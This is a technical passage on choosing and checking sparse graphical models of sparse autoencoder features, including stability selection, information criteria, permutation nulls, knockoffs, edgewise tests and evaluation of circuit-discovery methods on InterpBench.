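### Measuring disagreement among the edges themselves

Lowering the cut-off is one possible fix, but choosing it to allow a given number of neighbours per node amounts to choosing the density, which one could do directly. To allow graphs with as few as 10 neighbours per node at 131,072 nodes, the cut-off would have to be about 0.00015 instead of 0.05.

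Another option is to average only over pairs that at least one subsample joined, but the result then depends on the number of subsamples. Suppose each subsample joins a random 0.1% of pairs. With 20 subsamples, the average instability of the pairs joined at least once is about 0.096. With 100 subsamples it is about 0.021, because most of these pairs are then joined in only 1 of the 100 graphs. Drawing more subsamples would therefore bring pure noise below the 0.05 cut-off.

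It is better to divide by the number of edges. For two subsample graphs, the expected share of edges in one that are missing from the other is

Σ θ(1 − θ) / Σ θ,

with both sums over all pairs. For the random graphs with 2.5% density this is 97.5%, which makes the problem obvious. It is essentially the measure in *Stable network inference in high-dimensional graphical model using single-linkage* (2024), which counts the edges on which two graphs differ and divides by the total number of edges in both. The StARS rule doesn't carry over directly, because the first edges to appear at a large λ are often unstable, so the share can start high before it falls. It makes more sense to plot it against λ and report its value for the chosen graph.

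Müller and colleagues measure the stability of small patterns of edges instead of single edges. They count how often each node appears in each position of the graphlets (connected subgraphs) with up to four nodes. The correlations between these counts across nodes summarise each graph in 55 numbers, and the average distance between the summaries measures how much the graphs' overall shape varies between subsamples. Their method, G-StARS, uses edge stability to find a range of acceptable penalties, then picks the penalty in that range with the least graphlet variation. It had higher F1 scores than StARS in every simulation, with up to 400 nodes, mainly because it found more true edges with only slightly lower precision.

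However, G-StARS doesn't solve the density problem. It only searches penalties up to the one where the density bound above reaches the cut-off, so the subsample graphs at every candidate penalty have a density of about 2.57% or more. On data for 627 types of gut bacteria, it chose a smaller penalty than StARS (0.127 instead of 0.194), and therefore a denser graph. Graphlet variation could still help if we searched much larger penalties.

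The standard cut-off of 0.05 can also be too strict. Müller and colleagues simulated 4,000 samples from a graph with two hubs, each weakly linked to 19 nodes. The default StARS penalty gave a graph with too few edges. The true graph appeared at a penalty where the edge instability was about five times the cut-off, close to a local minimum of the graphlet variation. A fixed cut-off therefore doesn't mean the same thing for graphs of different sizes and link strengths.

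StARS also takes a lot of computation, since 20 subsamples and 20 penalties require 400 fits. Müller and colleagues reduce the work by using two subsamples to find a range of penalties, so the remaining subsamples can skip the slow fits at small λ. For the gut bacteria, this cut the running time on a laptop from almost 11 days to about 6 hours, with the same result.

### Stability selection

Stability selection uses subsamples to choose the edges, whereas StARS uses them to choose λ. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) draw about 100 random halves of the data, estimate a graph from each, and keep the edges that appear in at least a share τ of the graphs. They recommend a τ between 0.6 and 0.9. The method can use a single λ or a range. With a range, an edge's share is the highest it reaches at any λ in that range. Stability selection aims to include few false edges, whereas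 StARS tries to include every true one.

It comes with a bound on the expected number of false edges:

expected false edges ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) P),

where P is the number of possible edges and q is the average number of edges that one half of the data gives, counting every λ in use. With 1,000 nodes there are 499,500 possible edges. If q = 1,000 and τ = 0.9, the bound is 1,000,000 / (0.8 × 499,500), or about 2.5 false edges.

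To prove the bound, suppose every false edge has the same chance of appearing in a graph estimated from half the data. If the estimator is no worse than guessing, that chance is at most q/P. Two halves that don't overlap are independent, so a false edge appears in both with probability at most (q/P)². An edge that appears in a share τ of all halves must appear in both halves of at least a share 2τ − 1 of the splits. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity reaches a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value), a false edge does so with probability at most (q/P)²/(2τ − 1). Summing over at most P false edges gives the bound.

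Stability selection doesn't have the density problem of StARS, because q² grows quickly when the graphs are too dense. With 131,072 features and τ = 0.9, allowing one expected false edge in total limits q to about 83,000, or 1.3 neighbours per feature. Allowing 1,000 expected false edges raises the limit to about 40 neighbours.

The weak point is the assumption that all false edges are equally likely, because two unrelated features from the same topic are much more likely to gain a false edge than a random pair. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the assumption is stronger than one would like, but the bound held up well in their tests, where the assumption probably failed. They simulated outcomes from real genetic predictors, so they knew which predictors mattered. On 160 genes with the bound set to 30 false edges, the selected graph also changed very little over most of the range of λ.

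Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove the assumption by bounding the number of selected edges that have a low probability of appearing in a graph estimated from half the data, instead of the number of false edges. The bound holds for any estimator, but it doesn't cover false edges that have a high probability of appearing. They draw the halves in complementary pairs, so that each pair uses all the data, and recommend 50 pairs.

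They also tighten the bound by making mild assumptions about the distribution of selection frequencies. On a cancer dataset with 1,908 genes and 50 samples, using the tighter bound selected 5.1 genes on average, compared with 1.1 for the original, at the same nominal error level. The method worked less well in simulations when neighbouring variables correlated at 0.75 or more, which is a concern for dictionaries with many near-duplicates.

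Twin features are a particular problem. With 1,000 independent samples and twins that correlate at 0.999, the earlier regression for unit 1 dropped one of the twins about two times in three. Each twin appears in only about two thirds of the graphs, so a τ of 0.9 removes both edges. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related group appears. Here at least one twin appears in every graph, so the link to the group survives.

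### Information criteria and automatic calibration

BIC tends to choose too many edges in large graphs because it doesn't account for the huge number of possible edges, some of which will improve the fit by chance. Foygel and Drton (2010), in *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models*, study a version that charges more for each edge:

−2ℓ + E log n + 4γE log p,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, E is the number of edges and γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary BIC. They fit graphs at 100 penalties, refit each without a penalty, and choose the one with the lowest score. This needs no subsamples, so it is much cheaper than StARS.

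In their simulations, with up to 800 samples, positive values of γ gave far fewer false edges than BIC, and cross-validation gave the most. Positive values also missed some edges when the links were weak, so they chose γ = 0.5 as a compromise. Their proof that the criterion eventually finds the true graph requires a larger γ when p is large compared with n. For γ = 0.5, p must grow more slowly than √n. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, √n exceeds p only when there are more than 268 million independent samples.

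The criterion measures whether a link is distinguishable from zero, and with a big corpus even very weak links are. Adding an edge with partial correlation r lowers −2ℓ by about nr². With 16,384 features, ten million samples and γ = 0.5, the criterion adds 35.5 for each edge, so it favors including any edge with a partial correlation above about 0.0019. Many of these links would be real but too weak to be of interest.

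Tokens are also not independent. In the earlier example, ten million tokens were equivalent to about 196,000 independent ones, so chance alone would produce partial correlations of around 0.0023. If we entered ten million as n, about 40% of unrelated pairs would pass the extended BIC. Stability selection also fails if we split the tokens at random, because both halves then come from the same documents. The chance correlation they share is about five times as large as the noise that differs between them, so false edges can replicate almost perfectly. We should therefore draw whole documents for the subsamples, both here and in StARS.

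The extended BIC has less support for on/off codes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* used it to set the penalty for its Ising model, but *GraphInfer* (2026), a software package for graphical models, treats it as only a heuristic for sparse discrete data because the proofs cover Gaussian graphs. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) also warns that small changes in the data can lead information criteria to different sets of edges. It instead uses StARS to set two penalties, with subsamples half the size of the dataset.

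Recent work also tries to choose the settings of stability selection automatically. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) measures how consistent the whole set of selected variables is across subsamples, not just each variable separately. It then looks for a penalty that gives high stability with as little loss of predictive accuracy as possible. The user no longer has to choose the penalty, but the quality of the automatic choice is still limited by the measure it optimises.

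### A biased estimator repeats its errors

A stable edge doesn't depend on which samples we happened to draw, so checking stability helps guard against sampling noise, but not against errors that the estimator makes on every subsample.

In the earlier four-unit example, the nodewise lasso joins units 1 and 4, which have no direct link, at every penalty that keeps their true edges to units 2 and 3. Combining 250 independent copies of this pattern gives 1,000 units. With λ = 0.1 and plenty of data, nearly every subsample gives the same 1,500 edges, of which 250 are false, so the StARS instability is close to zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound gives at most 5.6 false edges because it assumes that all false edges are equally likely to be selected. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, but it doesn't count these 250 edges because they are selected so often.

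Changing the estimator between subsamples can help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose a randomised lasso, which multiplies the penalty on each predictor by a random factor in every fit. In the regression for unit 1, the lasso selects unit 4 only if 0.6 times the sum of the penalties on units 2 and 3 exceeds the penalty on unit 4. If each penalty is either λ or 2λ with equal probability, this happens 62.5% of the time instead of always. The false edge then appears in about 39% of graphs under the AND rule and 86% under the OR rule, so a τ of 0.9 removes it under either rule. At λ = 0.1, the true edges still appear every time. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) has a similar aim but adds random noise to the data instead of varying the penalty.

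Neither approach removes edges caused by something outside the graph. Three units that share one hidden cause had partial correlations of 0.26 with each other. This dependence is present in the data, so it will appear in every large enough subsample. Subsampling also keeps the same network, dictionary and corpus, so it can't show which edges would change with another dictionary or corpus.

Missing edges can be just as stable. When twin features hide each other's edge to unit 1 under the AND rule, those edges appear in none of the graphs. Their θ is then zero, so StARS counts them as perfectly stable.

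## Checking edges against chance and across datasets

Even a recurring edge can arise by chance, because some pairs of features are especially prone to false edges. Researchers can use a null graph to help estimate how many recurring edges to expect by chance. They build it by running the same estimator on data in which they have destroyed the dependence between features.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses this kind of check on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. A preliminary run used layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, a dictionary of 131,072 features, and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. About 134 features were active per token on average.

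### From activations to 57,047 edges

The preliminary run had six steps:

1. Record the features' activations on randomly chosen text.
2. Correlate every pair of features, and keep only the strongest significant correlations as candidate neighbours.
3. For each feature, try a range of penalties and run the nodewise lasso on its candidates.
4. Join two features only if each selects the other (the AND rule).
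5. Shuffle each feature's column separately, and estimate a null graph from the shuffled data.
6. Do this for 30 resamples, and count how many times each edge appears in the real and null graphs.

The ICML paper screens differently. It uses "support-based screening", which presumably picks candidates by the tokens on which features fire.

Step 2 converts each correlation r to a Fisher score, ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For independent Gaussian variables and n samples, this score times √(n − 3) is roughly standard normal, which gives a p-value for each pair. With m pairs and a target rate α, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i whose p-value is at most αi/m, and keeps every pair up to that rank. If the p-values are valid and their dependence is not too unusual, this keeps the false discovery rate (the expected share of false results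 among those reported) at or below α.

The p-values are not valid for features that are mostly zero. If two features each fire on 2 of 200 tokens and share one of them, their on/off values correlate at 0.49, and the Fisher score gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The probability of sharing at least one token by chance is actually 2%. Shuffling deals with this problem because it keeps each feature's firing rate, so similar coincidences occur in the null data. But the null data must go through the same screening as the real data.

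These are the results for all 30 resamples:

| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Expected by chance | Estimated false discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 run | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 runs | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 runs | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 runs | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 runs | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 runs | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 runs | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated rate is the expected count divided by the count found. Two runs are enough to bring it below the target of 10%, so the final graph has 57,047 edges. Its features have less than one neighbour each on average, whereas StARS at its usual cut-off would have needed subsample graphs with thousands of neighbours per feature.

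The 3.5% is an average over all 57,047 edges. For the 25,618 edges that appeared in exactly two runs, the rate is about 7%, because chance would produce 1,871 such edges. An edge can also beat chance without being reproducible. About 91% of the edges appeared in fewer than 10 of the 30 runs, so a new sample of the same size would probably miss most of them. Stability selection usually requires an edge to appear in 60% to 90% of the graphs, so it would keep only a small fraction of these edges.

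The null also doesn't match the real data exactly. If 196,273 of the 204,609 edges were due to chance, at most 8,336 could be real, but about 55,000 more edges appeared at least twice than chance predicts. The shuffled data must therefore produce more edges that appear only once than chance contributes to the real graphs. This may be because real neighbours take up places on the candidate lists that chance correlations fill in the shuffled data. If so, 3.5% overestimates the share of edges between completely independent features.

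The expected counts also show that some pairs are much more prone to false edges than others. They imply about 6,600 edges per null graph, and if every pair had been equally likely, only about two pairs would have appeared in more than one of the 30 null graphs, not 1,981. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound for stability selection assumes that all false edges are equally likely, which is not the case here.

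### The modules come from 302 edges

The estimated 3.5% rate and the descriptions of the modules are evidence about different graphs. The manual inspection covered only the 302 edges that appeared in every run, about 0.5% of the final graph. These edges join 227 features, of which 98 are in one connected component and the rest are in much smaller ones.

The small components with several features are mostly about grammar. One has nine features for possessive pronouns, another has nine for forms of "to be", and a third has seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Two more, with five features each, cover "has been" and negation. The large component contains communities for proper names and for "the" plus a noun, but also some groups that mix technical jargon, legal language and code.

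Requiring an edge to appear in every run probably favours edges between features for common grammatical words. Each run used 200 activation samples per feature. If these were 200 tokens of ordinary text, a feature would have to fire on about 2% of tokens to have an even chance of firing at least once in every one of the 30 runs. That is almost 20 times the average rate, and features for common grammatical words are the most likely to reach it. Modules of rarer concepts may exist among the other 56,745 edges, but we can learn very little about them from the 302.

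Most of the tiny components seem to be duplicated features with similar directions. The AND rule can isolate near-duplicates, as it did with the twins earlier, so it may cause some of the separation between modules.

Plausible descriptions are also weak evidence that a module is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could score highly, although few features reappeared in other training runs. A fairer test would be to mix the modules with random groups of features that have the same firing rates, and have readers judge how coherent each group is without knowing which groups are modules.

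### FineWeb, WMDP-bio and simpler measures

The ICML paper applied its method to FineWeb and to WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. The resulting graphs were sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Some of the organisation was common to both datasets and some was specific to one.

The paper also found that neither the cosine similarity of the features' directions nor their raw correlation explained the graphs well. In the preliminary run, edge strength was only weakly related to cosine similarity, with a lot of scatter. This suggests that the graph isn't just a harder way to compute a simpler measure, but it doesn't show that the graph is better, because a graph of pure noise would also be unrelated to cosine similarity.

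The comparison with raw correlation has another problem when candidate edges are selected by correlation. The candidates then all have fairly high correlations, so differences in correlation can explain less. A more informative test would be to build three graphs with the same number of edges, using the strongest cosines, the strongest correlations and the lasso, and compare how well their edges recur in documents that weren't used to build any of them.

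### What a shuffled null can rule out

Shuffling every column separately makes all features independent of each other. If an edge appears more often in the real data than in the shuffled data, we can conclude that some dependence exists, but not that the two features are directly linked. This test is easy to pass for SAE features. Clarke and colleagues found many clusters of features that fire together, especially in small dictionaries, and concluded that researchers cannot rely on SAE features being independent.

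The resulting error rate can be too low, as the earlier set of 1,000 units, made from 250 copies of the four-unit pattern, shows. With plenty of data and λ = 0.1, the nodewise lasso returns 1,500 edges, of which 250 (17%) are false. Shuffling removes all the dependence between units, so the null graphs are empty and the estimated false discovery rate is 0%.

Two features with a hidden common cause can also pass the shuffle test. In 100,000 tokens, the two features from earlier that shared only a topic would fire together about 100 times. After shuffling, we would expect only 10, give or take 3.

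Shuffling single tokens can also make the null distribution too narrow, because it destroys the similarity between tokens of the same document. In the earlier example, that similarity made chance correlations about seven times larger. A simple fix is to cut documents to the same length and shuffle whole documents separately for each feature. Each feature then keeps its pattern within documents, but its documents no longer line up with those of other features.

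### Nulls that keep the indirect dependence

To test whether a link between two features is direct, we need null data that preserve any dependence that runs through the other features. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey, 2026) describes several ways to do this.

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature's activations only among samples where the other variables have the same values. In the topic example, we would shuffle one feature's activations separately inside and outside the topic. The expected number of joint firings is then 100, the same as in the real data, so the edge disappears.

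This works well for one known topic but not for a whole dictionary. With 134 of 131,072 features active on an average token, hardly any two tokens match on all the other features. We could match only on a feature's estimated neighbours, but then the test relies on the graph it is supposed to check. Matching tokens that are only similar leaves some indirect dependence. Pan and colleagues note that with many variables, even the nearest samples tend to be far apart.

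Conditional randomisation tests for a direct link between features i and j by replacing feature i with random draws from a model of its distribution given the remaining features. One version, the holdout randomisation test, trains a predictor of feature j from all the other features and measures its error on held-out samples. It then repeatedly replaces feature i in those samples with new draws and measures the error each time. If the two features are directly linked, the real values of feature i should give a lower error than most of the draws. With B draws, the p-value cannot be below 1/(B + 1).

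Because of this minimum, testing large graphs takes a lot of computation. For Benjamini–Hochberg to report 57,047 edges out of 8.6 billion pairs at a false discovery rate of 10%, the p-values must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, so every pair needs around 1.5 million draws. Screening down to 33 million pairs would reduce this to about 5,700, provided that the screening and the test use different documents. Otherwise, the test would cover only pairs that already looked strong by chance in the same data. Pan and colleagues save computation by fitting a normal distribution to fewer draws, but such small p-values depend on the far tail of that distribution, where the fit is least reliable.

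### Knockoffs

The knockoff method tests all the predictors of one outcome variable together. Each predictor gets an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same relationships with the other predictors but no direct link to the outcome. More exactly, swapping any predictors with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all predictors and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must be independent of the outcome given the real predictors.

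The three-unit chain shows why this tests for direct links. Suppose we predict unit 3 from units 1 and 2. A knockoff of unit 1 has the same 0.6 correlation with unit 2 as unit 1 does, so it correlates at 0.36 with unit 3. Unit 1 has the same indirect correlation with unit 3, so it has no advantage over its knockoff. Unit 2 does have an advantage, because it correlates at 0.6 with unit 3, while its knockoff can have a correlation of only 0.12. If we used a shuffled copy of unit 1 instead of a knockoff, unit 1 would look important because the copy would correlate at zero with both other units.

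The method fits one model, such as a lasso, to the real predictors and the knockoffs together. For each predictor it computes W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff. A predictor without a direct link is equally likely to have a positive or negative W, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are false. For a target rate q, the cut-off is the smallest t for which

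(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to SAE features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with film review sentiment as the outcome. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features, recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences, and selected 129 at q = 0.1. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored below their knockoffs by the margin required for selection.

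The result concerns which features predict sentiment, not edges between features. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian model, but the features are not Gaussian, so the guarantee on false discoveries doesn't strictly apply. Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns, although some negative values are expected by chance. The 383 features that were not selected may include real predictors of sentiment that the test was too weak to detect.

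To estimate a graph, we could run a separate knockoff regression for each feature, with that feature as the outcome. Because of the 1 in the formula, each regression at q = 0.1 must select either at least ten neighbours or none, so this would find almost nothing in a graph where features average fewer than one neighbour. Combining the W values from all the regressions avoids this minimum for each feature, but the guarantee for a single regression doesn't automatically extend to the combined list.

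Near-duplicate features also weaken knockoff tests. If two standardised features correlate at 0.99, each must correlate at 0.98 or more with its own knockoff, which leaves little difference to detect. The equi-correlated construction that Enkhbayar used makes every feature correlate equally with its own knockoff, so one pair of near-duplicates can weaken the test for the whole dictionary.

### Edgewise tests and their error rates

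An edgewise test gives each possible edge an estimate with an error bar. The lasso coefficient can't serve as this estimate because the penalty has shrunk it. The debiased lasso corrects it in three steps:

1. Run the nodewise lasso for unit a, and take the residual rₐ.
2. Predict unit b from all the units except a with another lasso, and take the residual r_b.
3. Add cov(rₐ, r_b) / cov(x_b, r_b) to b's coefficient from step 1.

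In the chain at λ = 0.1, the lasso gives unit 2 a coefficient of 0.5 for predicting unit 1. The two residuals have a covariance of 0.07, and unit 2 has a covariance of 0.7 with its own residual, so the correction is 0.07/0.7 = 0.1. Adding this to the coefficient gives the true value of 0.6.

The correction is accurate only when the penalty is small. For the false edge in the four-unit example, λ = 0.1 gives a coefficient of 0.071, and the correction leaves it unchanged. At λ = 0.01, the coefficient is 0.0071, and the correction reduces it to 0.001. If the penalty is too large and there is plenty of data, an edgewise test could therefore confirm a false edge with great confidence.

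Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Graphical Model Inference with Erosely Measured Data*, extend the method to data where some pairs have far fewer joint measurements than others, and add a procedure to control the false discovery rate. Each error bar depends on how often the two units and their neighbours were measured together. Their example uses the measurement pattern of a single-cell dataset where joint measurements per pair range from 12 to 366. In a simulated chain, a simpler method that used the smallest number for every pair found no edges, while theirs recovered the chain most accurately of the methods compared. Joint measurements would be similarly uneven if someone combined feature activations from several corpora without recording every feature on all of them.

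When every pair has n samples, the theory requires n to be much larger than ((dₐ + d_b + 1) log p)², where p is the number of features and dₐ and d_b are the numbers of neighbours of the two units. With 131,072 features and only one neighbour each, this expression is about 1,250, ignoring constants. So 200 samples per run would be far too few for such a test.

A related test, the generalised covariance measure, can use any kind of model to predict each of the two units from all the others. It multiplies the two residuals sample by sample and tests whether the average product is zero. With enough data, only one of the two models needs to be correct, as long as both converge quickly enough. In the earlier AND example, a linear test would report a false edge between features C and D, but a model that represents "A and B both fire" would remove it.

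Pan and colleagues warn that these tests often exceed their stated error rates, either because the sample is small or because the model is wrong. To correct for this, they propose keeping the real predictors but replacing the outcome with an artificial one generated from a known subset of them. An optimiser searches for the artificial outcome that produces the most false positives, and the method then lowers the test's nominal level until the error rate is acceptable even in that case. For a 10% target, this could mean running the test at 3%. The guarantee holds only if the real relationship between predictors and outcome belongs to the class the optimiser searched.

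Error control often produces much smaller graphs. *A Bayesian framework with adaptive elastic nets* (2026) analysed 26 genes in breast cancer patients at a nominal level of 5% and found 8 of 325 possible edges. Some methods without error control gave much denser graphs. The 8 edges largely overlapped with the other methods' results, which is reassuring, but without the true network nobody can tell how many real edges the smaller graph missed.

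### Another corpus

To see which edges depend on the corpus, we can estimate the graph again from different text. FineWeb and WMDP-bio are a reasonable pair because FineWeb is general and WMDP-bio is specialised. It is better to compare the overlap between corpora with the overlap between two separate sets of documents from the same corpus, which shows how much agreement is possible at that sample size. An overlap greater than chance would mean little, because two random graphs with 57,047 edges each would share fewer than one edge on average.

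Edges that appear in only one corpus are harder to interpret, because the estimator may have missed them in the other. Suppose every edge is real in both corpora, but the estimator has an independent 50% chance of finding it in each. Two thirds of the edges it finds would then appear in only one graph and wrongly look corpus-specific. Biology features that rarely fire on general web text will add many more such edges, because the estimator has little data there to detect them.

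Estimating both graphs together reduces the problem, because both datasets can provide evidence for the edges they share. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* does this for 71 inflammatory proteins in people who later developed lung cancer and in matched controls, choosing from 400 pairs of penalties. The method separates edges that exist in only one group from edges whose strength differs between groups, and the second kind may be common between corpora. For example, two chemistry features could be directly linked in all text, but more strongly in scientific papers.

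### A retrained dictionary

Retraining the SAE with another random seed changes the nodes, so we first have to match features between the two dictionaries. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, a feature had a match in another run about 75% of the time on average. An edge can recur only if both of its features do. If features recur independently, the probability of this is about 0.75², or 56%, for two randomly chosen features, so even a perfect estimator would lose almost half of such edges. For two features from the stable group, each of which recurs in at least 95% of runs, the probability is at least about 90%.

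We should therefore report how many edges recur among those whose features both have a match. This measures the estimator more fairly but covers fewer of the rare features. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Comparing groups makes more sense for unstable features, since the subspaces they cover do recur. If one dictionary links feature A to three fragments of a concept and another links it to two different fragments, both graphs connect A to the concept even though no edge matches.

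The type of SAE affects this check too. In dictionaries that keep only the 64 largest feature activations, 10% of features were unstable. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation had fewer than 1% unstable features, but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. More training helped only up to a point, with about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues' control with random weights would also be useful for graphs. We could run the same text through an untrained copy of the model, train an SAE on its activations and estimate a graph. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different activations, so it could have features for particular words, and edges between words that tend to occur close together. If the trained model's graph contains little beyond such edges, it reflects the text rather than what the model learned.

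### Another subset of nodes

The last check keeps the corpus and the dictionary but drops some of the features. Dropping nodes changes the correct graph, though in a predictable way. If K is the set of features we keep and R is the set we remove, the precision matrix of the smaller set should be

Θ_KK − Θ_KR Θ_RR⁻¹ Θ_RK.

Removing unit 2 from the chain, for instance, should join units 1 and 3, as it did earlier. Removing units can also correctly make an edge disappear. In the four-unit example, units 2 and 3 have a partial correlation of −0.72 only because units 1 and 4 depend on both, so dropping units 1 and 4 should remove that edge. In general, a new edge should appear only between features that had a path through the removed ones. We can therefore predict the smaller graph from the full one and compare it with a direct estimate.

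This check can catch errors that subsampling tokens misses. When twin features masked each other's link to unit 1 under the AND rule, the missing edges looked perfectly stable across subsamples. The full graph has no path from unit 1 to either twin, so it predicts no edge between unit 1 and the remaining twin when we drop one. But when we estimate the graph directly without the dropped twin, we do find that edge.

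Faller and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea for causal graphs in their self-compatibility test. It runs a causal discovery algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checks whether a single causal model could produce all the results. If the algorithm outputs that A causes B for one subset and that B causes A for another, at least one of the results must be wrong. Compatible results can still all be wrong, because a topic that no feature represents will link the same features in every subset that contains them.

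## Testing the estimators where the wiring is known

The previous checks compare a graph with chance or with other estimates of the same graph, so they can miss errors the estimator makes every time. Calibration can catch these errors. We run the estimator on a system whose connections we know, count the mistakes, and judge whether it would make similar ones on a language model's features. The last step is the hardest because systems with known wiring are usually much smaller and simpler than an SAE dictionary.

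### Scoring a graph against the answer

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges we would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. An empty graph's SHD equals the number of true edges, so an estimator with a higher SHD did worse than returning no edges. SHD counts missed and false edges equally, so studies often report precision and recall too.

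Some methods only rank the pairs and leave the cut-off to the user. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random true edge ranks above a random absent one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC overstates performance on sparse graphs. Suppose a cut-off finds 80% of the true edges and wrongly includes 5% of the absent ones. If 1.5% of pairs have a true edge, only about 20% of the reported edges are real. If there are 131,072 features with 10 neighbours each, only about 0.1% are real. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does reflect sparsity, since guessing scores the edge density.

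The easiest way to test an estimator against a known graph is to simulate data from that graph. But if the simulation satisfies all the estimator's assumptions, the result is closer to a best case than a typical one. In the earlier simulation by Vinci and colleagues, which used settings from cortical recordings, the graphical lasso returned 642 edges, of which at most 118 (18%) could have been right. Their adjusted penalty returned 204 edges, of which at most 58% could have been right.

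Simulations can also reveal the answer by accident. In a simulated chain of three units, where each unit equals the previous one plus fresh noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the units by variance gives the right order. Yin and colleagues cite work by Reisach and others, which found that some methods for inferring the direction of edges had done well on simulated graphs by exploiting this pattern, which real data may not have.

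### Transformers with planted circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with known circuits. Most of the circuits come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. Compiled networks are poor test cases because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to implement the same circuits.

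The training method uses interchange interventions. Each intervention runs the network on one input but replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. The method makes the same swap in the original program and trains the network to give the same output. This alone doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so the method also penalises any change in the output when one of their activations is swapped. The networks in the main evaluation passed both tests on all the validation data.

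The planted circuits seem mostly correct. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

The networks' weights were distributed much like those of a normally trained transformer. But their gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly, were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect scores. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients are one reason edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, did poorly. EAP-ig, a variant that averages gradients at several points between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from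 the best method. A method's rank on this benchmark may therefore depend partly on how the circuits were planted.

### CircuitLasso on InterpBench

CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, is close to the nodewise lasso but regresses each component only on earlier ones. If H contains the activations, with one row per unit and one column per prompt, it chooses the matrix A that minimises

‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ Σ |aᵢⱼ|,

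where aᵢⱼ must be zero unless unit i comes before unit j in the network's computation. Each nonzero aᵢⱼ is an edge from i to j, so no AND or OR rule is needed.

Fixing the order removes one source of false edges. In the earlier example, where independent units 1 and 3 both feed unit 2, accounting for unit 2 created an edge between units 1 and 3. CircuitLasso never accounts for unit 2 when predicting unit 1 or unit 3, so it avoids creating a false edge this way. It can still join two components because they share a cause that is not among the predictors.

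To get the data, Yin and colleagues averaged each activation over each prompt's tokens. They used the same prompts as EAP and EAP-ig, half of them deliberately corrupted. CircuitLasso doesn't intervene on the network's activations, but these prompts may vary the relevant inputs more than ordinary text would.

They tested 17 InterpBench tasks. Sixteen use Tracr circuits, and the other is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper calls IOI a real task, but its network has a planted circuit too. The rows on individual edges and the empty graph below come from adding up the paper's results for the 16 Tracr tasks:

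| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP | Empty graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean SHD, all 17 tasks | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 | |
| Mean SHD, 16 Tracr tasks | 2.35 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| True edges found, out of 53 | 43% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Reported edges that are true | 76% | 75% | 56% | |
| Mean seconds per task | 16.3 | 49.1 | 33.7 | |

Yin and colleagues claim that CircuitLasso matches the accuracy of the best intervention-based method with less computation. The table supports this on these tasks, though EAP-ig found somewhat more edges. The two methods had the same SHD on 11 of the 16 Tracr tasks and differed by at most 1 on the rest. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had the lowest mean SHD, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

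CircuitLasso's absolute accuracy is less impressive, with only 29% fewer errors than an empty graph. It beat the empty graph on 11 tasks, tied on two and did worse on three. It found no true edges on four tasks. Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges, so finding or missing one edge in those circuits changes recall by 50 percentage points.

Missed edges make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the 16 tasks, compared with 75% for EAP-ig and 72% for EAP. Yin and colleagues consider missed edges the better kind of error, since false edges usually cause more trouble in practice. But raising the penalty in any lasso increases the share of errors that are missed edges, and in an empty graph that share is 100%. The share of reported edges that are correct is more informative, and for CircuitLasso it is about three quarters.

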